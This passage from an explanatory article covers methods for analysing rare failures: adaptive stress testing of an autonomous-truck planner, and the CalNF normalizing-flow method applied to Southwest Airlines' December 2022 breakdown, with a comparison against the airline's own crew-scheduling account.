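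The patterns also reflect how AST searches. The agent often pushed the perceived position to the right unnecessarily before applying the leftward bias that caused the collision. Warner and colleagues attribute this to the reward, but the reward is higher for zero error than for a push in either direction, so incomplete training may be a better explanation. Because AST tends to settle on one pattern, the three groups of failures are not necessarily three separate weaknesses in the planner.

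The study diagnoses failures but does not report a repaired planner. It covers one scenario with small variations, and the researchers did not examine how well the simulated failures match those of a real truck. Torc's engineers could use the patterns as test cases for a new version, but they would then have to search for that version's own failures.

### Working back from a failure that happened

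After a real breakdown, engineers try to explain what was recorded, as in the propeller example, where the question was why a drone had drifted. *Rare event modeling with self-regularized normalizing flows* (Dawson, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for this, CalNF (*calibrated normalizing flows*), and applies it to the breakdown of Southwest Airlines' schedule in December 2022.

In the airline problem, the design x is the published flight schedule, and the disturbance y consists of conditions that the public records don't show, such as how many aircraft each airport had in the morning. The records are the actual departure and arrival times. Bayes' rule gives

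p(y | records) ∝ p(y) · p(records | x, y)

In a failure search, the likelihood is an indicator that equals 1 for any failure. Here it measures how well y explains the particular delays that occurred.

Failure records are so scarce that a flexible model trained on four bad days can fit incidental details of those days. The usual remedy is to train a second model on normal days and penalise the failure model for departing from it. But nobody knows in advance how strong the penalty should be, and if it is too strong, the failure model represents the breakdown as an ordinary day.

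CalNF instead trains one normalizing flow, the kind of invertible network used in bridge sampling, for normal and failure conditions together. The flow takes a label made up of K numbers, with K = 5 in the experiments, and the label determines which distribution it produces:

1. Draw K random sets of failure records from the originals, with replacement, so that some records appear more than once in a set and others not at all.
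2. Give the normal records a label of all zeros. Give each failure set its own label, with a 1 in one position and zeros elsewhere.
3. Train the flow to produce a plausible distribution of y for every label. A penalty on the KL divergences between the K failure distributions discourages the flow from fitting the peculiarities of one set.
4. Search for the label that best explains all the failure records together. In practice, the program alternates between this step and the training.
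5. Sample the flow with that label to get likely explanations of the failure.

For a distribution q(y), the training maximises

average over q of [log p(records, y | x) − log q(y)]

This quantity is called the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO). The first term rewards explanations that are plausible and fit the records, and the second rewards variety. As with AST under an entropy reward, leaving out a whole explanation lowers the objective only slightly, so the flow may capture one explanation of the failure and miss another.

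### Checks on problems with known answers

Dawson and colleagues tested CalNF on four problems. They knew the right answer for two, an artificial two-dimensional distribution and a simulated survey that infers underground rock density from seismic waves. For the other two, a real drone with a disabled control surface and the airline network, they could only check how well the model explained failure records kept out of training.

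The table compares CalNF with an ensemble, which combines separate flows trained on random sets of failure records. Higher scores are better, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

| Problem | Failure records used for training | Unknowns in y | CalNF | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial distribution | 20 points | 2 | −0.90 ± 0.10 | −0.84 ± 0.14 |
| Seismic survey | 4 surveys | 100 | 46.4 ± 0.3 | 46.1 ± 0.4 |
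| Damaged drone | 58 points from one flight | 21 | 7.55 ± 0.60 | 6.65 ± 0.98 |
| Four airports | 4 days | 24 | −2.11 ± 0.13 | −2.23 ± 0.06 |

The seismic survey gives the most convincing evidence for CalNF. Only CalNF's samples showed the correct shape of the underground layers, although the scores are close. Dawson and colleagues write that CalNF did better than the baselines on every problem, but the ensemble scored slightly higher on the artificial distribution. The method that penalises departures from normal conditions did worse than CalNF on all four problems.

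CalNF's advantage is least clear on the airline problem. An ensemble trained without any normal days scored −2.07 there, slightly better than CalNF. Removing the normal days, the label search or the random sets from CalNF also made almost no difference. Removing the normal flights on the drone problem lowered the score from about 7 to −9, so CalNF clearly can learn from normal records, but there is little sign that doing so helped on the airline problem.

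Accuracy also depends on the number of failure records. On the artificial problem, with 1,000 normal points, accuracy began to fall when there were fewer than about 50 failure points (5% of the normal points), and it dropped sharply with fewer than 20 (2%).

### What CalNF inferred about Southwest

A winter storm reached Denver on December 21, 2022. Over the next ten days or so, Southwest cancelled more than 16,000 flights and disrupted travel for about two million passengers. Dawson and colleagues analysed the first four days, before the airline began flying empty aircraft to reset the network.

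Their model covers the ten busiest airports and has 140 unknowns, including travel times, the time an aircraft needs on the ground, delays around the runway, cancellation rates and the number of aircraft at each airport in the morning. It moves through the day in steps of 15 minutes. In each step, the chance that an airport cancels a departing flight is

1 − (1 − b) · S(10 × aircraft available / flights due to depart)

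where b is the airport's baseline cancellation rate and S is an S-shaped function that rises towards 1. Dawson and colleagues write that the chance approaches 1 as aircraft run out. But S(0) is 0.5, so the printed formula gives only slightly more than 50% when no aircraft are left. With half as many aircraft as departures, a shortage adds less than one percentage point.

In an analysis of the four busiest airports, CalNF inferred longer runway delays at Denver, Chicago Midway and Dallas Love Field, but not at Las Vegas. This matches the weather, since only the first three had severe cold. The model had no weather data, so the match is a useful check.

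The main result is that CalNF found no unusual shortage of aircraft on the first morning, then a growing one at Las Vegas, Phoenix and Dallas over the next three days. Las Vegas and Phoenix had no severe weather, but nearly half of the aircraft due to end up there passed through Denver or Chicago Midway. MIT's *Learning how to predict rare kinds of failures* (2025) gives the example of an aircraft that starts in California, flies to Denver and ends the day in Las Vegas. A storm in Denver can therefore leave Las Vegas short of aircraft.

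### The missing crews

Southwest's managers and pilots gave a different account. In *Strengthening Airline Operations and Consumer Protections*, the airline's chief operating officer, Watterson (2023), told the US Senate that a weather problem had become a crew-scheduling problem by December 24. A quarter of the airline's flight crews are based at Denver and Chicago Midway, and they usually work three days at a time across the network. When their first flights were cancelled, their later flights had no crew. The scheduling staff could not keep up with the changes, and the software could not reassign crews whose records were out of date.

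Murray (2023), testifying for the pilots' union at the same hearing, also blamed crew scheduling. He quoted a December 26 message in which Watterson said "We had aircraft that were available" but that the technology could not match crews to them. Southwest Airlines (2023), in a review with the consultancy Oliver Wyman, named three root causes: poor winter equipment and staffing, waves of late cancellations that forced schedulers to work by hand, and poor coordination between teams.

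CalNF could not have found the crew problem, because none of the model's 140 unknowns represents crews. Leaving crews out gives a crew shortage a prior probability of zero, which no data can raise. Suppose a flight leaves Las Vegas three hours late because its pilots are stuck in Denver. The public records show only the delay, so the model has to attribute it to something it contains, such as a missing aircraft. Even if the model included crews, the data could not change the relative probabilities of a crew shortage and an aircraft shortage if both would produce the same records.

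Both accounts may be partly right. Southwest could have had enough aircraft in total but too few in Las Vegas, and a crew stuck in Denver also leaves its aircraft there. The accounts also cover different periods. Travel Weekly's *Did an unrealistic schedule precede Southwest's meltdown?* reports that more than 13,000 of 16,700 cancellations came between December 24 and 29, whereas the CalNF analysis ends on December 24. The analysis may therefore explain how the trouble first spread but not why it lasted. Southwest's records of where its aircraft and crews were each morning could resolve much of the disagreement.

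### What one breakdown can establish

One recorded breakdown proves that the system can fail, and a model fitted to it can show which explanations are compatible with the records. But a single breakdown is very weak evidence of how often such failures occur. If an airline had one breakdown in ten winters, a 95% confidence interval for its rate would run from about once in 400 winters to more than once every two winters. Dawson and colleagues acknowledge that CalNF doesn't estimate the risk of failure.

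The four failure days held back for testing came from the same storm and the same breakdown as the four used for training. Testing on them shows whether the model can explain other days of that breakdown, not whether it would explain a new one.

Dawson and colleagues suggest that falling aircraft numbers at airports such as Las Vegas might warn of future disruptions, and MIT reports that Fan's laboratory is working on a system to monitor this in real time. To show that the warning works, they would have to find the same decline before other breakdowns and count how often it appears when no breakdown follows. Murray lists nearly a dozen smaller breakdowns at Southwest over 15 years. The one in October 2021, which began with thunderstorms in Florida and led to more than 2,200 cancellations, would be a natural test case.

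The cause can't be identified from Southwest's recovery either, because the airline made many changes at once. It bought deicing trucks and engine covers, upgraded its crew software, and put network planning and daily operations under one senior leader. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Consent Order* (2025) reports that Southwest ranked eighth among the ten largest US airlines in the share of flights completed in 2022, and third in the first nine months of 2025. The department attributes this rise to the airline's investments, especially the $112.4 million spent on its operations control centre, but a before-and-after comparison can't show which changes mattered.

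### An imagined failure and a recorded one

The two studies apply Bayes' rule to different kinds of evidence:

| | Truck planner | Southwest |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A collision that the engineers suppose | Delays and cancellations that occurred |
| Disturbance y | Errors in the perceived position of a vehicle | Hidden conditions in the network |
| Source of the prior | A sensor requirement | Model assumptions, with normal days to guide training |
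| More failures to study | Available by simulation | Only from other breakdowns |
| Main doubt | Whether such errors would occur on the road | Whether the model contains the real cause |

Torc's engineers can change the planner and run the search again, but they can't learn from more simulation whether a real sensor produces the errors they found. The Southwest failure actually happened, but nobody can rerun that week with more crews or aircraft.

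Dawson and colleagues propose to connect the two approaches by using the distribution that CalNF learned from the breakdown to stress-test new schedules and recovery plans. The disturbances would then come from a real event instead of an engineer's guess. But a repair based on their current model could address only the causes that the model includes. For example, it might station more spare aircraft in Las Vegas, which would not help if the aircraft were already there but had no crews to fly them.
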